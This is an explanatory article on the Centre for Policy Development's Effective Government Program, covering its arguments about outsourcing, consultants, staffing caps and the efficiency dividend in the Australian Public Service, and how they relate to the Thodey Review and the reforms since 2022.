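# The Centre for Policy Development's Effective Government Program and Australian Public Service Reform

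## What is the Effective Government Program, and what is it trying to change?

The Effective Government Program is a research program of the Centre for Policy Development (CPD), an independent Australian think tank founded in 2007. Much of the program's work concerns the Australian Public Service (APS), the permanent and politically neutral staff of Australia's federal departments and agencies. CPD's researchers have argued for years that the APS has lost much of its expertise because of budget cuts, outsourcing and regularly buying advice from outside firms. They want governments to rebuild that expertise.

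The Centre for Policy Development argues that the Australian Public Service (APS) has lost capability, meaning the skills, experience, institutional memory and systems that let a public service advise, regulate and deliver. Travers McLeod, then the Centre's chief executive, and Terry Moran, then its chair, summarised the case in their *Submission to the Inquiry into the current capability* (2021), which they sent to a Senate committee. They wrote that the APS no longer had enough people with recent experience of running large systems in health, education and community services. In their view, it relied too much on generalists and often took policy innovation to mean applied microeconomics. McLeod and Moran wanted more investment in public sector capability, a stronger sense of profession inside the APS, and services fitted to particular places. They also wanted government to return to delivering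 some services directly, or at least to have a public benchmark for judging private providers.

### The public service and the rules on its size

APS staff collect federal taxes, pay pensions, process visas, enforce regulations and write much of the advice on which ministers act. Ministers, who are elected politicians, make the decisions and answer for them in parliament, while a senior official called a secretary runs each department under them. When a government loses an election, its ministers leave but the officials stay, and they may spend the next three years undoing a program they carried out for the other party. The arrangement depends on officials who know their field well enough to warn a minister against a bad idea, and who have served long enough to have seen it tried before.

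The APS employed about 185,000 people in mid-2024 and has grown since, but it is only one part of the public sector. The Centre for Policy Development's *False Economies* (2014) uses the wider term "public sector", which also covers teachers, police, health workers, the defence force and employees of government-owned corporations such as the ABC, the national broadcaster. State governments employ most of the teachers, police and health workers. Some of CPD's early evidence therefore comes from state services, although its later complaints are mostly about the APS.

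Two budget rules underlie those complaints. The older one is the efficiency dividend, which the Hawke government introduced in 1987. It cuts the running-cost budgets of federal agencies by a percentage each year. Running costs include salaries, rent and computers, but not the pensions and grants that an agency pays to the public. At a rate of 2.5 per cent, an agency that starts with $100 million has $97.5 million after one year and about $90.4 million after four, before any adjustment for prices or new duties.

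The efficiency dividend cuts agencies' budgets in advance by the productivity gain they are expected to make, and leaves managers to find the savings. The rationale is sensible, since competition pushes private firms to become more productive and government agencies such as the tax office have no competitors. But the cut applies whether or not an agency becomes more productive, and at the same rate for a bloated agency as for one that found its savings years ago. CPD made this objection in 2014, when the government was raising the rate to 2.5 per cent. The Canberra Times' *Centre for Policy Development attacks budget cuts to efficient public service* reported its warning of across-the-board cuts to services "regardless of their utility".

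The federal government later capped staff numbers as well, from 2015 until Labor abolished the cap after the 2022 election. The cap applied to each agency's average staffing level (ASL), a count of employees over the year that adjusts for part-time hours. It did not count outsiders, so an agency could still hire consultants, who are outside firms or people that produce a defined piece of work, usually advice, in a limited period. It could also hire contractors, who perform duties over an extended period much as employees would.

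Suppose an agency has reached its ASL cap of 1,000 and has money for twenty more programmers. It cannot put them on the payroll, but it can hire the same twenty people through a labour-hire company, and its ASL stays at 1,000 even if the company's margin makes them more expensive. The cap could therefore make the APS look smaller on paper without reducing the work done or the money spent. CPD is most concerned that the knowledge those twenty people gained would leave with them when the contract ended.

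### Who runs CPD, and who pays for it

John Menadue and Miriam Lyons founded CPD to counter what they saw as a preoccupation with short-term fixes in Australian policy making. Menadue, the first chair, had run the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, the department at the centre of the APS, in the 1970s. Moran held the same post from 2008 to 2011 and later chaired CPD for six years. The businesswoman Sam Mostyn succeeded him as chair in October 2022, according to the Centre for Policy Development's *CPD thanks Terry Moran, welcomes Sam Mostyn as Chair*. Having led the APS, Menadue and Moran were unusually well placed to notice a decline in it, but they may also have judged their successors harshly.

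Mostyn left in 2024 when she was appointed Governor-General. The present chair is Zoe Whitton, a specialist in climate and sustainable finance. In August 2026, the Centre for Policy Development's *Meet the team* page listed Andrew Hudson as chief executive and Allison Orr as chief operating officer. Hudson succeeded McLeod, first in an acting role. Anne Tiernan, a scholar of public administration, sits on the board and chairs the research committee, so the organisation's leadership still includes expertise in how government works.

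CPD is small but has grown quickly. CivicGraph's *Centre For Policy Development Limited*, a compilation of public registers, gives its revenue as $606,000 in 2017 and $3.2 million in 2023. Of the 2023 revenue, $2.8 million came from donations and $371,000 from government. CPD's staff amounted to about 17 full-time positions. CivicGraph also lists two contracts with the Department of Home Affairs, together worth $266,000, one of them running from April to October 2026. CPD has therefore sold work to the APS itself, though on a far smaller scale than a large consultancy.

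The Centre for Policy Development calls itself independent and non-partisan. According to its *Our supporters* page, it has no formal or financial relationship with any political party and endorses none. Its *Funding Policy* sets a target that no donor provide more than 30 per cent of the budget, and commits the organisation to naming all donors on its website except those who forbid it. No donor may change or veto research. These rules are decent, but they allow anonymous donors, and the 30 per cent limit is only a target.

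They concern parties and money, though, and the Centre for Policy Development (CPD) is open about having opinions on the state. Its *Discover CPD* page lists "A government that is active and effective" among its values. Someone who thinks the federal government should do much less will disagree with the program's first premise before considering any evidence.

### From *False Economies* to *Embedding Progress*

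The line of work is slightly older than the program's name. CPD's earlier Public Service Research Program produced *False Economies*, and by July 2016 Sturrock (2016), in *Submission to the Productivity Commission’s Inquiry into Human Services*, was describing Effective Government as one of CPD's three key research programs. Its remit is broad. The Centre for Policy Development's *Effective Government Program* page mentions long-term policy problems, good services, shocks from abroad and public trust in institutions, and lists major reports since 2015 on employment services, settlement and migration, criminal justice and early childhood. The main works on government itself, or with a direct bearing on it, run as follows:

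- *False Economies* (June 2014) examined what politicians mean by the efficiency of government and how badly chosen cuts can cost more than they save.
- *Grand Alibis* (December 2015), by Farrow, Hurley and Sturrock, linked declining public sector capability to poor services for disadvantaged people.
- *Settling Better* (February 2017) dealt with how refugees find work and settle in Australia.
- *What Do Australians Want? Active and Effective Government* (December 2017) covered public attitudes to democracy, government and the delivery of services.
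- The *Blueprint for Regional and Community Job Deals* (September 2020) set out a more local way of helping people into work.
- *Embedding Progress* (2025) is a guide for governments and public servants who want to turn goals about wellbeing into actual policy.

Between the fourth and fifth of these, CPD also made its case to the Thodey Review, the independent review of the APS that businessman David Thodey chaired in 2018 and 2019.

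*False Economies* (Stone, 2014), the first report on the list, distinguishes three kinds of efficiency that people confuse, and the other reports use its terms. Technical efficiency is doing the most work with the fewest resources, allocative efficiency is putting resources into the right job, and dynamic efficiency is the ability to take up new technologies and ways of operating. An office that uses few resources to process a pointless form is technically efficient but not allocatively efficient. An agency that sacks its systems staff may look technically efficient for a couple of years but then be unable to replace an ageing computer system.

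Under these definitions, a budget cut can't be called an efficiency gain until someone has checked how it affected the work. Stone thinks governments often skip this check because savings are easy to measure and make the news, while a slower or worse service is hard to quantify. He finds a second error in outsourcing, where governments turn to a market even though the conditions that make markets efficient are absent.

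Stone's best example is Queensland, which in 2011 spent $120 million on keeping more public works expertise in government than Victoria did. He reports evidence that this may have saved the state around $350 million through better management of building projects. That would be a striking return, but the saving is uncertain because the two states differ in many other ways.

The report was less hostile to the private sector than its title suggests. Stone concluded from the limited data available that the public and private sectors are about equally efficient, with each better at some jobs. For example, public hospitals did better on diagnostics and prosthetics, and private ones on pharmaceuticals and general hospital charges. Moran, who wrote the foreword as president of the Institute of Public Administration Australia, thought that Australia's system of public administration worked "reasonably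 well". Seven years later, his name was on a submission that described the public service as weakened from within. The tone is very different, though the two positions are compatible if the damage was slow or if later cuts caused most of it.

Timing may be part of the explanation. *False Economies* appeared just after a federal budget that was expected to cut 16,500 public service jobs in two years, according to the Centre for Policy Development's *False economies, including Good, better, best*. CPD compared this with the Howard government's early cuts in the 1990s, after which staff numbers rose again within a few years. According to CPD, the skills lost in such cuts do not automatically return when the government rehires.

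The Community and Public Sector Union, which represents APS employees, helped to pay for *False Economies*, along with the Becher Foundation and the law firm Slater & Gordon. The report discloses this and notes that its conclusions are not necessarily those of the funders. A union has an interest in research that finds that public servants are efficient and that cuts are wasteful. CPD's current funding policy rules out sponsorship of publications, so it might now avoid an arrangement like the one in 2014.

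CPD objects to governments' reliance on consultancies, but it released *Settling Better* with the support of the Boston Consulting Group, one of the world's largest management consultancies. CPD disclosed this to the Senate committee in 2021, in the same paragraph that lists its warnings about the erosion of public service capability. *Settling Better* is about refugee settlement, and there is no sign that the firm influenced what CPD wrote about consultants.

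### Is the program still running?

The Effective Government Program still exists in name, but barely. Its page was still online in May 2026, but the recent work it listed dated from 2023 and concerned early childhood education. The latest item on *Australia’s Public Sector*, an older Centre for Policy Development page for the program's work on the public service, is an October 2021 newspaper article about management consultants.

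The change of labels came with a new strategy for 2024 to 2027. The Centre for Policy Development's *Zoe Whitton appointed Chair of CPD* lists four focus areas: wellbeing government in Australia, social services reforms, a just transition to clean energy in Australia and Indonesia, and forced migration in Southeast Asia. The site's menu showed the same four in August 2026. Effective Government is not among them, although CPD still included it in a list of programs in April that year. The strategy treats better policymaking as a theme for all of CPD's work.

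Much of the work has continued under the new headings. The Centre for Policy Development's *Annual Report 2025* (2025) describes briefings on *Embedding Progress* for officials in the departments of Prime Minister and Cabinet, Treasury and Finance. It also covers *Avoidable Costs*, which examines what governments spend on problems they could have prevented and recommends special units inside government to find such spending. In social services, CPD is promoting collaborative commissioning, in which agencies and providers work out together what a community needs before they design and fund anything. CPD's survey of what Australians want from government is now annual and is called the *Purpose of Government Pulse*.

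CPD now writes less about the APS as a workforce. The chapter on new approaches to government in its 2025 annual report is about wellbeing and prevention, and does not mention consultants, staffing limits or the efficiency dividend. CPD's sharpest writing on those subjects dates from 2014 to 2021, and most of it was addressed to Coalition governments that were then cutting the service or capping its size.

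## Why does CPD say that outsourcing and consultants weaken government?

CPD thinks that governments learn how to run a service mostly by running it. When a government pays a company or charity to do the work instead, it may get a cheaper service, but its own staff stop learning how to run it. Few people notice at first, because the officials who used to do the work are still employed there. The lost knowledge becomes a problem years later, when a minister wants to change the service and those officials have retired.

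### How the damage builds up

In *Grand Alibis*, Farrow and colleagues trace this process through the federal employment department. Until 1998, public servants in the Commonwealth Employment Service (CES) helped unemployed people to find work. The government then closed the CES and paid private and community organisations to do the job. The officials who stayed became contract managers, who ran tenders and checked on providers. Many of the early managers had worked in the CES, but their successors had never helped a jobseeker. Lisa Fowkes, a former head of the employment services provider Job Futures, told CPD that the newer managers were "obsessive about computer screens".

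An agency in this position is a poor judge of what it buys. Suppose a provider finds work for only a fifth of the clients who are hardest to place. That could be a bad result, or a good one in a town with few jobs, and an official who has never done the work has little evidence except the provider's own reports. The agency also struggles to design a different service because it no longer employs people who have tried one. So it renews the contract with a few changes, or pays a consultant to tell it what to do. Either way, its staff get more practice at buying services but still don't learn to deliver them, and they depend even more on outsiders the next time.

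Contracts also make policy slower to change. A senior public servant told CPD that a department can easily alter a service it runs itself, but the usual way to get a provider to accept a new contract term is "to put money on it".

CPD's second claim is that outsourcing makes it easier to shift blame. When a service fails, the minister can blame the provider, the provider can blame the department's rules, and the department can blame the economy. Each may be partly right. Farrow and colleagues call these excuses "grand alibis" and think they allow a bad service to continue for years. Governments had alibis before outsourcing too, especially in a federation, where Canberra and the states can blame each other. But a contract adds another party to blame, and its confidentiality clauses can hide the evidence about who is right.

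A government can outsource without losing all its knowledge. New Zealand's Ministry of Social Development kept running one employment program itself in Wellington and Whanganui so it could compare its results with those of contractors. Britain hired private firms to help the long-term unemployed but left the short-term unemployed to civil servants. Farrow and colleagues admire both arrangements, so their criticism is of outsourcing that leaves no public provider.

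*False Economies* had already made part of the economic case for this argument. Stone argued that the cost of a cut often falls outside the budget that records the saving. For example, New South Wales was spending $1,364 million a year on rail subsidies, but he put the benefits of Sydney's trains at $2,071 million or more, partly because they keep cars off the road. He used Queensland's public works staff as his example of a knowledgeable buyer. But Stone also ranked Australia's public sector among the most efficient in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. He did so in 2014, after 27 years of the efficiency dividend and 16 years of outsourced employment services, so the damage was either modest or not yet visible in such rankings.

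### Employment services as the main evidence

Farrow and colleagues chose employment services because Australia had outsourced them more thoroughly than other human services, such as health, disability support and aged care. They held a roundtable in March 2015 with officials, unions, providers, academics and consultants, interviewed people from the industry over several months, and analysed the department's figures on who found work. Many of the interviewees are anonymous. Four unions, including the main public service union, helped fund the research.

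By the early 1990s, many people inside and outside government thought the CES was rigid and unimaginative, and a deep recession had left large numbers of people out of work for years. The Keating government introduced some competition from 1994. The Howard government then outsourced the whole service within 18 months and, according to CPD, without any meaningful pilot.

The new system worked fairly well for people who were nearly ready for a job. The department sorted jobseekers into four streams, from the most job-ready in Stream 1 to the most disadvantaged in Stream 4. In the year to June 2015, about 55 per cent of people in Stream 1 were in work three months after taking part, as Sturrock reported in CPD's 2016 submission to the Productivity Commission, the government's economic research and advisory body. The figures for Streams 2, 3 and 4 were 40, 33 and 22 per cent, and most of those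 jobs were part-time or casual. The government's cost per successful placement had fallen steadily, and the OECD praised Australia's methods for keeping people looking for work.

Outcomes may have worsened for people who had been unemployed the longest. Around 30 per cent of those out of work for three years or more found jobs in the year to March 2015, compared with close to 50 per cent of a similar group under the Job Network, the system that ran until 2009. Farrow and colleagues warn that the labour market had weakened in between and that the two programs differed, so the figures are not directly comparable.

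The account of how providers behaved is more convincing. Under the early contracts, some providers concentrated on the clients who were easiest to place, a practice known as creaming, and "parked" the difficult ones, collecting the upfront fee and doing the bare minimum. The department responded with detailed rules, and by 2015 a body representing providers was complaining that they ran to thousands of pages. The rules reduced the flexibility that had been a main reason for outsourcing, and small providers dropped out or lost ground to large ones. The number of organisations delivering the service fell from about 330 in 1998 to 66 in 2015.

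Competition also discouraged providers from sharing what worked. One person in the industry compared sharing to giving away a secret recipe. This mattered most for Stream 4, where 93 per cent of jobseekers had at least three barriers to employment, such as illness, addiction or unstable housing, and needed help from several services at once. In 2011 the government paid for pilots in which employment providers worked with drug counsellors, homelessness services and others. Intensive help from experienced staff made a difference, but CPD doubted that the main system had the money or structure to provide it widely.

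*Grand Alibis* acknowledges two large gaps in its evidence. First, it cannot show how a public service would have performed with the same clients, budget and economy. Sturrock conceded that the lack of a control group made the system's effect hard to assess. A stingy public service might have neglected Stream 4 too. Second, the statistics describe jobseekers, while the evidence that officials lost skills comes mostly from interviews. A formal review of the department's capability took place after 2010, but the government never published it.

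The report therefore shows that an outsourced system had serious faults and gives a believable account of how officials lost touch with it. It can't show how much this loss of touch caused the faults, and one case is weak evidence about services that are easier to specify in a contract, such as cleaning or payroll.

Farrow and colleagues expected similar losses in disability services, which were then moving into a national market. New South Wales planned to stop providing front-line disability services by July 2018, and a union estimated that about 14,000 workers would move to non-government employers. Western Australia's own scheme, which ran beside the federal one, drew on two decades of experience with local coordinators. Its average support package cost $24,508, compared with $33,657 in the federal trial. Farrow and colleagues said it was too early to draw firm conclusions, and a comparison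 of two districts could easily reflect differences between their clients.

Eight years after *Grand Alibis*, a parliamentary inquiry examined Workforce Australia, the latest version of the outsourced employment system. Its 2023 report made 75 recommendations and called for an end to the 30-year privatisation experiment in a system worth $9.5 billion, according to summaries on CPD's website. The report strengthens CPD's case that the system failed, but it is weaker support for the claim about lost skills, because badly designed payments could cause the same failure even when officials are well informed.

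### From services to advice

The Centre for Policy Development (2018) applied the same reasoning to consultants in a submission to Parliament's Joint Committee of Public Accounts and Audit, which was examining an Auditor-General's report on federal contracts. The value of consultancy contracts that agencies justified by a need for specialised or professional skills had risen from about $250 million in 2012–13 to about $520 million in 2016–17. The auditor cautioned that the figures for later years were probably understated by more than those for earlier years, so the true rise may have been steeper.

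CPD attributed the increase to years of lost capability. According to the submission, the APS now lacked people who could write business cases and project plans or do sophisticated financial planning, which is fairly ordinary work for a large organisation. A senior participant at a CPD roundtable in November 2017 said there was "no policy brain" in governments that had come to rely on outside advice.

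The figures are consistent with that explanation, but also with others. Agencies may have needed some of the skills for only six months, which would not justify hiring permanent staff. CPD complained that agencies were using consultants as contractors, and it named the staffing cap as one cause of the rise. To the extent that the cap caused the rise, the rise doesn't show that agencies had lost skills.

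In its submission, CPD accepted that consultants could be useful for bringing in the latest management techniques from abroad and teaching them to public servants, especially during a decade of digital change. But it complained that nobody could tell whether any teaching took place. Neither the auditor nor agencies' annual reports explained how hiring a consultant made the APS better able to do the job next time.

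### What CPD would change

CPD's most distinctive remedy is the Net Public Impact Test, which Farrow and colleagues proposed in 2015. Before a government outsourced a human service, the law would require an independent agency to assess all the financial, economic, social and administrative effects and publish the result. The assessment would cover any damage to the government's reputation, lost capability, weaker accountability to the public and knock-on costs in related services. In 2014 the National Commission of Audit, a government-appointed review of spending, had found no formal federal process for deciding what to outsource. One senior official told CPD that departments often skipped even a cost-benefit analysis.

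In a hypothetical example, a department spends $20 million a year on a counselling service, and a company offers to run it for $17 million. Over a five-year contract, the saving appears to be $15 million. An assessor then subtracts $5 million for running the tender and managing the contract, $2 million for redundancy payments, and $2.5 million for extra visits to public clinics by people the company turns away. If the company fails, the department will need $12 million to rebuild its team. The assessor thinks there is a one-in-four chance of that, so subtracts another $3 million. That leaves a saving of $2.5 million, and the minister has to decide whether it is worth having less public information about the service.

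If the chance of failure is one in two, the expected cost of rebuilding doubles to $6 million and the department loses $500,000 by outsourcing. The decision depends on a probability that nobody knows, and CPD did not explain how to estimate it or how to put a dollar value on institutional memory. The test would still force officials to write down their guess where others could challenge it, which is better than leaving the cost at zero. A fairer version would also apply to services that government already runs, because keeping a bad public service has costs too. Because CPD designed the test for human services, it may not cover the consultancy contracts that worried CPD in 2018.

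The Centre for Policy Development wanted skills transfer to be a measurable condition of those contracts. For instance, a contract for a forecasting model might require the agency's own staff to update the model unaided before the final payment. The idea is cheap and sensible, but a consultancy has little reason to teach a client so well that it no longer needs the consultancy, and an agency with no spare staff has nobody available to train.

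CPD also wanted government contracts to be more transparent. Farrow and colleagues proposed that federal and state auditors review confidentiality clauses before anyone signs them, because contractors are not subject to some of the audit and freedom of information rules that bind agencies. The auditors could only request changes, so a department could presumably refuse.

If more work returned to government, the Centre for Policy Development did not want departments in Canberra to run all of it. The 2018 submission suggested experiments with fairly independent public agencies, modelled on schools and hospitals. Such agencies are close to the people they serve, and a department can hold them to account for results without managing them day to day. CPD said that they "arguably" had a better record than departments, but it offered no systematic comparison. The proposal does at least address the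 old complaint about the CES, a single national service with a reputation for inertia.

### What the polls show

CPD has long said that the public agrees with it. In September 2015 the polling firm Essential Research asked people, for CPD, how important it was that government keep the skills to deliver social services directly. Farrow and colleagues reported that 82 per cent said it was important, with 48 per cent answering "very important" and 34 per cent "somewhat important".

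CPD's later accounts of these polls do not quite match. The 2018 submission gave 82 per cent for 2017. *The capability of the Australian Public Service*, a reprint of CPD's 2021 submission to the Senate, gave "three in four" for 2017 and 2018 together and nine in ten for June 2020, and called the result striking. But the lowest figure in the series was 77 per cent, in 2018, according to *Purpose of Government Pulse* (Moore and Hammerle, 2025). "Three in four" therefore rounded the starting point down and made the rise look larger than it was.

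| Poll | Very or somewhat important |
|---|---|
| September 2015 | 82% |
| 2017 | 82% |
| 2018 | 77% |
| June 2020 | about 90% |
| 2022 | 90% |
| 2024 edition of the *Pulse* | 83% |
| January 2025 | 85% |

The 83 per cent in the table comes from APS Reform (2025), a federal government document that cites CPD's polling as evidence of what the public expects.

Support did rise during the pandemic, and was 13 points higher in 2022 than in 2018. The February 2022 poll had 1,069 respondents, according to The Canberra Times' *The notion of small government demonstratively failed through rolling crises*. With samples of about that size, chance alone would rarely produce a gap of more than about three points between two polls. Most of the rise had disappeared by the 2024 edition. The 2015 and January 2025 results differ by only three points, so the polls show high and fairly steady support apart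 from the temporary rise.

The wording may have changed as well. The 2015 question was about keeping these skills "rather than paying private companies and charities to deliver these". Moore and Hammerle print a version without that comparison, though the Centre for Policy Development's *Purpose of Government Pulse* (2024) still described the results as a preference for keeping the skills over outsourcing. If recent respondents saw only the shorter question, it was easier to agree with because they did not have to choose.

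Neither version mentions cost, and few people will say that a government should be unable to do things. Politics may also affect the answers. In 2020, under a Coalition government, Coalition voters supported public capability more than others did, while in January 2025, under Labor, support was highest among Labor voters, by four points. In an earlier poll that Farrow and colleagues cite, people thought government services more accessible, accountable and affordable than the alternatives, but less caring and less personal, particularly compared with those of charities.

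### The case for competition

Free-market critics, such as the Centre for Independent Studies in Sydney, focus first on the size and cost of the public service. They argue that a bigger APS is not necessarily more capable, and that an agency with no competitors has little reason to improve. The CES supports their case because it had the in-house experience that CPD values and still served the long-term unemployed badly.

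The Harper Review of competition policy, led by the economist Ian Harper, made a more careful version of the case in its March 2015 report. It recommended that governments separate policy and funding from regulation and delivery, and act as stewards of a market in which users have more choice. A department that both funds and provides a service may be tempted to protect its own staff from a better competitor. The key idea is contestability, which means that another provider could replace one that performs poorly. A public agency can compete and win, so contestability does not require outsourcing. As Farrow and colleagues acknowledge, the review also warned against tendering services out simply to get the lowest price.

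In its November 2015 response, the government cited employment services as one model of consumer choice. CPD's Sturrock replied that this market had moved away from its own goals, with fewer providers and more rules than at the start. He saw too little evidence that governments should confine themselves to stewardship, and he feared that the Productivity Commission would treat markets as the default. CPD also argued that officials need to know a service well to steward it. If they can't recognise creaming, users will be choosing among providers who all do it.

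The two sides are closer than their rhetoric suggests. CPD wants to keep some delivery in public hands partly so that government can make a "credible threat" to take work back from providers who fail. This is also a form of contestability, with government as the potential competitor. Sturrock also suggested that the department serve a control group of jobseekers itself, to compare its results with the market's. Australia once had something like this in Employment National, a government-owned company that grew out of the CES and competed for clients until mid-2003. Farrow and colleagues mention it only in a footnote and do not examine how well it did.

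## What did CPD want from the Thodey Review, and what came of it?

In a speech in November 2017, Terry Moran, then CPD's chair, said the APS was in "palliative care". That month CPD held a roundtable in Melbourne on the state of Australian democracy. The guests included the secretary of the industry department, the head of the main public service union and a senior partner at the Boston Consulting Group. According to CPD's *How can Australia’s democracy deliver?* (2017), a draft summary of the day, some guests thought the APS still compared well with public services abroad. They also saw gaps, such as too little knowledge of Asia, and wanted sustained investment to close them. Some asked for more public servants in the regions and fewer reorganisations that shift work between departments.

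The summary leaves out the harsher "no policy brain" remark, which CPD quoted to Parliament three months later.

### What CPD gave the review

Malcolm Turnbull, then prime minister, announced the Thodey Review on 4 May 2018. Thodey, a former chief executive of the telecommunications company Telstra, led a panel of six. Over the next 16 months the panel received 755 submissions and held hundreds of meetings.

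In 2021 the Centre for Policy Development told a Senate committee that it had provided "input" to the review in 2018 and 2019, but did not describe it. CPD's list of its submissions shows none to the review. The panel's bibliography names dozens of submissions to the review, but none from CPD. The only CPD submission it lists is one made to Parliament's public accounts committee in 2018. CPD may have given its views in a meeting, or in a document that the panel did not cite. The best guide to what it wanted is therefore what it told others at the time. It wanted the APS to employ people with the skills it had been buying, to make consultants pass on what they knew, and to keep some services in public hands.

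Two pieces of CPD's work appear in the panel's final report, *Our Public Service, Our Future* (Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, 2019). In a footnote, the panel cited CPD's 2018 submission to support its statement that contractors and consultants were doing work that APS staff used to do. The bibliography also lists Moran's March 2019 lecture on public sector reform.

CPD also had personal links to the review. The panel commissioned six research papers through the Australia and New Zealand School of Government, which trains public servants. Ben Rimmer and Nikolas Kirby, who both attended CPD's roundtable, and Anne Tiernan, who now chairs CPD's research committee, each co-wrote one of them. But the field of Australian public administration is small, and the three papers dealt with the states, integrity and ministers' offices. None was mainly about outsourcing.

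### What the panel found

The panel wanted a "service-wide transformation" but insisted the APS was not broken. It agreed with CPD that capability had declined, above all in strategic policy, meaning the ability to work out what is changing in the world and how the country should respond.

The panel could not measure this decline, because the APS did not collect enough data on what its staff could do. Only 54 per cent of agencies had a workforce plan. The panel relied instead on consultations, submissions and earlier reviews, much as CPD had. Its agreement with CPD is therefore weaker confirmation than it looks, because both drew partly on the same circle of officials, academics and unions.

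The panel gave four reasons for the decline:

- Urgent work for ministers crowded out long-term thinking.
- The culture of the APS often stopped people from using skills they already had.
- The staffing cap made it hard for agencies to keep some functions, including long-term policy work.
- Contractors and consultants were doing work that had been a core job of the APS, such as managing programs.

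CPD had concentrated on the last two. The first two would remain even if the government stopped hiring outsiders tomorrow.

The panel reported that a sample of 24 agencies had more than doubled their spending on contractors between 2012–13 and 2016–17, to $738 million. The value of consultancy contracts across the APS rose by only 41 per cent, from $386 million to $545 million, though the panel called this "a similar increase". APS wages and salaries stayed almost flat, at about $13.9 billion, while the programs staff administered grew considerably. Nobody counted how many contractors and consultants worked for the APS.

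The panel wanted agencies to build core skills in-house and use outsiders for non-core or intermittent work. It also wanted every such arrangement to pass knowledge on to APS staff, almost exactly as CPD had asked in 2018. But the panel left these decisions to agencies, guided by a service-wide workforce strategy. CPD's Net Public Impact Test, with its compulsory outside assessment, would have been much more intrusive.

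CPD and the panel also differed on the staffing cap. CPD had named it as one cause of the spending on consultants. The panel thought the cap had "undoubtedly achieved efficiencies" but now threatened capability, and it recommended that the cap be abolished only once the APS had shown it could plan its workforce.

To rebuild expertise, the panel proposed a "professions model" like Britain's. The British civil service had 28 professions, each with a head who set standards and tracked members' skills. The policy profession alone had 18,300 people. In the APS, specialists who wanted a senior job mostly had to become general managers. This fits CPD's complaint about too many generalists, but CPD's call for a "professions mindset" dates from 2021, so CPD may have been following the panel on this point.

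The panel also recommended a national framework for a place-based approach, which means designing and coordinating services around one community's needs. Governments and communities would decide together on local services. Panel members had visited Aboriginal communities in western New South Wales and seen a project in Bourke that tries to keep people out of prison by spending on the community. CPD wants a bigger role for federal officials, with local public servants who employ people, coordinate and buy services, license providers and deliver some services themselves. The panel was more cautious and stressed that the APS should respect the expertise of the states.

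One of the six panel members, the businesswoman Alison Watkins, was a director of the free-market Centre for Independent Studies, so shared ideology does not explain the review's overlap with CPD.

### The government's response, and Podger's criticism

The Morrison government published the report and its response in December 2019. It accepted 15 of the 40 recommendations in full and 20 in part, noted two and rejected three. It kept the staffing cap. The panel had feared that governments would again leave much of the work undone. It had counted at least 18 significant reviews of the APS in ten years, with little improvement in performance, and had asked for at least $100 million a year to get its own reforms started.

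Andrew Podger, a former Public Service Commissioner, thought the panel was making its work easy to ignore. Thodey had said in November 2018 that he wanted to focus on big ideas and that fifty recommendations would be a sign of failure. In *Response to David Thodey's Speech to ACT IPAA, 7 November 2018*, Podger (2018) replied that the great reviews of earlier decades had succeeded because of their detailed analysis of the evidence and their specific recommendations, which ministers could act on.

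Podger asked whether strategic advice had become weak because of reliance on consultants, pressure from ministers for quick tactical advice, a lack of money, or some mixture of these. The panel's final report lists causes but doesn't estimate how much each one matters, and Podger still thought it had too little analysis. The question is just as awkward for CPD, because if pressure from ministers did most of the damage, hiring fewer consultants will not repair much of it.

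Podger said much the same about *Ahead of the Game*, the 2010 reform blueprint from an advisory group that Moran led while he ran the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet. He considered it a broad plan "too easily forgotten or ignored". Moran's group had already recommended better strategic policy advice, but in 2017 the Productivity Commission found it hard to see any significant change.

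### CPD's evidence to the Senate in 2021

CPD drew new examples from the pandemic in its March 2021 submission to the Senate inquiry into APS capability. McLeod and Moran wrote that people had foreseen the risk of a new coronavirus years earlier, yet Australia had held no national pandemic exercise since 2008 and had let its medical stockpile run down. They blamed "blunt efficiency dividends" and a decade of lost capability. They also said that hotel quarantine and the vaccine rollout had left Australians uneasy about outsourcing essential services. Their latest example was a plan for private providers to carry out the assessments that decide who can join the national disability scheme.

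These examples vary in quality. The missing exercise was a failure of preparation, but ministers may have had other priorities, and CPD offered no evidence that agencies lacked the staff to run one. State governments ran hotel quarantine, so its faults are weak evidence about the APS. McLeod and Moran also credited government with lifting people out of poverty "overnight" and saving industries from collapse. APS staff had to pay out the money for this within weeks, which is hard to reconcile with the description of the service as being in palliative care.

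McLeod, Moran and their colleague Frances Kitt appeared before the committee on 6 August 2021. In *Text of Opening Statement*, McLeod (2021) praised the "stellar work" of the APS during the bushfires and the pandemic, then called the cumulative effect of its declining capability "frightening". He held successive governments responsible but said that the decline had sped up since 2013, the year the Coalition took office. He gave no measure of this, and the Thodey panel had been unable to find one.

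McLeod spent much of his statement on the APS's withdrawal from communities, which he said had happened while governments contracted out both the design and the delivery of services. As a result, he said, the federal government was "vacating the ideas business" and had forgotten how to run things well. He welcomed the new APS Academy, which trains public servants, but wanted a decade of renewal to make the APS the world's best public service. In November 2021 the committee's majority recommended abolishing the staffing cap, but the Morrison government again left it in place.

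### The reforms since 2022

After Labor abolished the cap in 2022, it commissioned an audit of employment, which found that 112 agencies had spent $20.8 billion on external labour in 2021–22, the equivalent of nearly 54,000 full-time workers. The Thodey panel could find only about $1.3 billion of spending on contractors and consultants. The audit covered far more agencies and also counted outsourced service providers, but the gap suggests that the government had known little about its own workforce. In 2023 the government opened Australian Government Consulting, a small unit of public servants that does consulting work for agencies.

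By the 2025–26 budget, the government claimed $4.7 billion in savings on consultants, contractors and labour hire since October 2022. The Australian Government's *Budget Paper No. 4* for that year lists $718.8 million of this as new. The savings suggest that agencies are buying less, but they don't measure whether agencies' own staff have learned to do the work.

A wider reform program began in October 2022, with 59 initiatives. By December 2025, 54 of them were complete or in delivery. Some are now law, including a requirement for regular independent reviews of agencies' capability and a ban on ministers directing agency heads on employment matters. The capability reviews may be the most useful change for testing CPD's argument, because they could supply the evidence that the Thodey panel lacked.

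The official evaluation, the Australian Public Service Commission's *Public service reform in a complex world* (2026), is favourable. It credits the program with better integrity, higher satisfaction with services and less spending on private firms for core work, and reports that 33 of 39 performance metrics met their targets. These findings warrant some caution, partly because the Commission was judging a program it helps to run. The 39 metrics leave out 12 of the program's 51, and "complete or being delivered" also covers an initiative that has barely started. The evaluators used existing data, most of it from before April 2025.

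The evaluators give much of the credit to the Secretaries Board, the committee of department heads that steered the reforms. If they are right, Podger was too hard on the board when he called it one of the questionable results of Moran's 2010 blueprint.

### How much of this was CPD's doing?

CPD called for several of these changes before they happened, but so did many others. About a quarter of the submissions to the Thodey Review discussed contractors and consultants, and most of those expressed concern. Several government agencies complained about the cap, as did the trade unions, which have much closer ties to Labor than CPD does.

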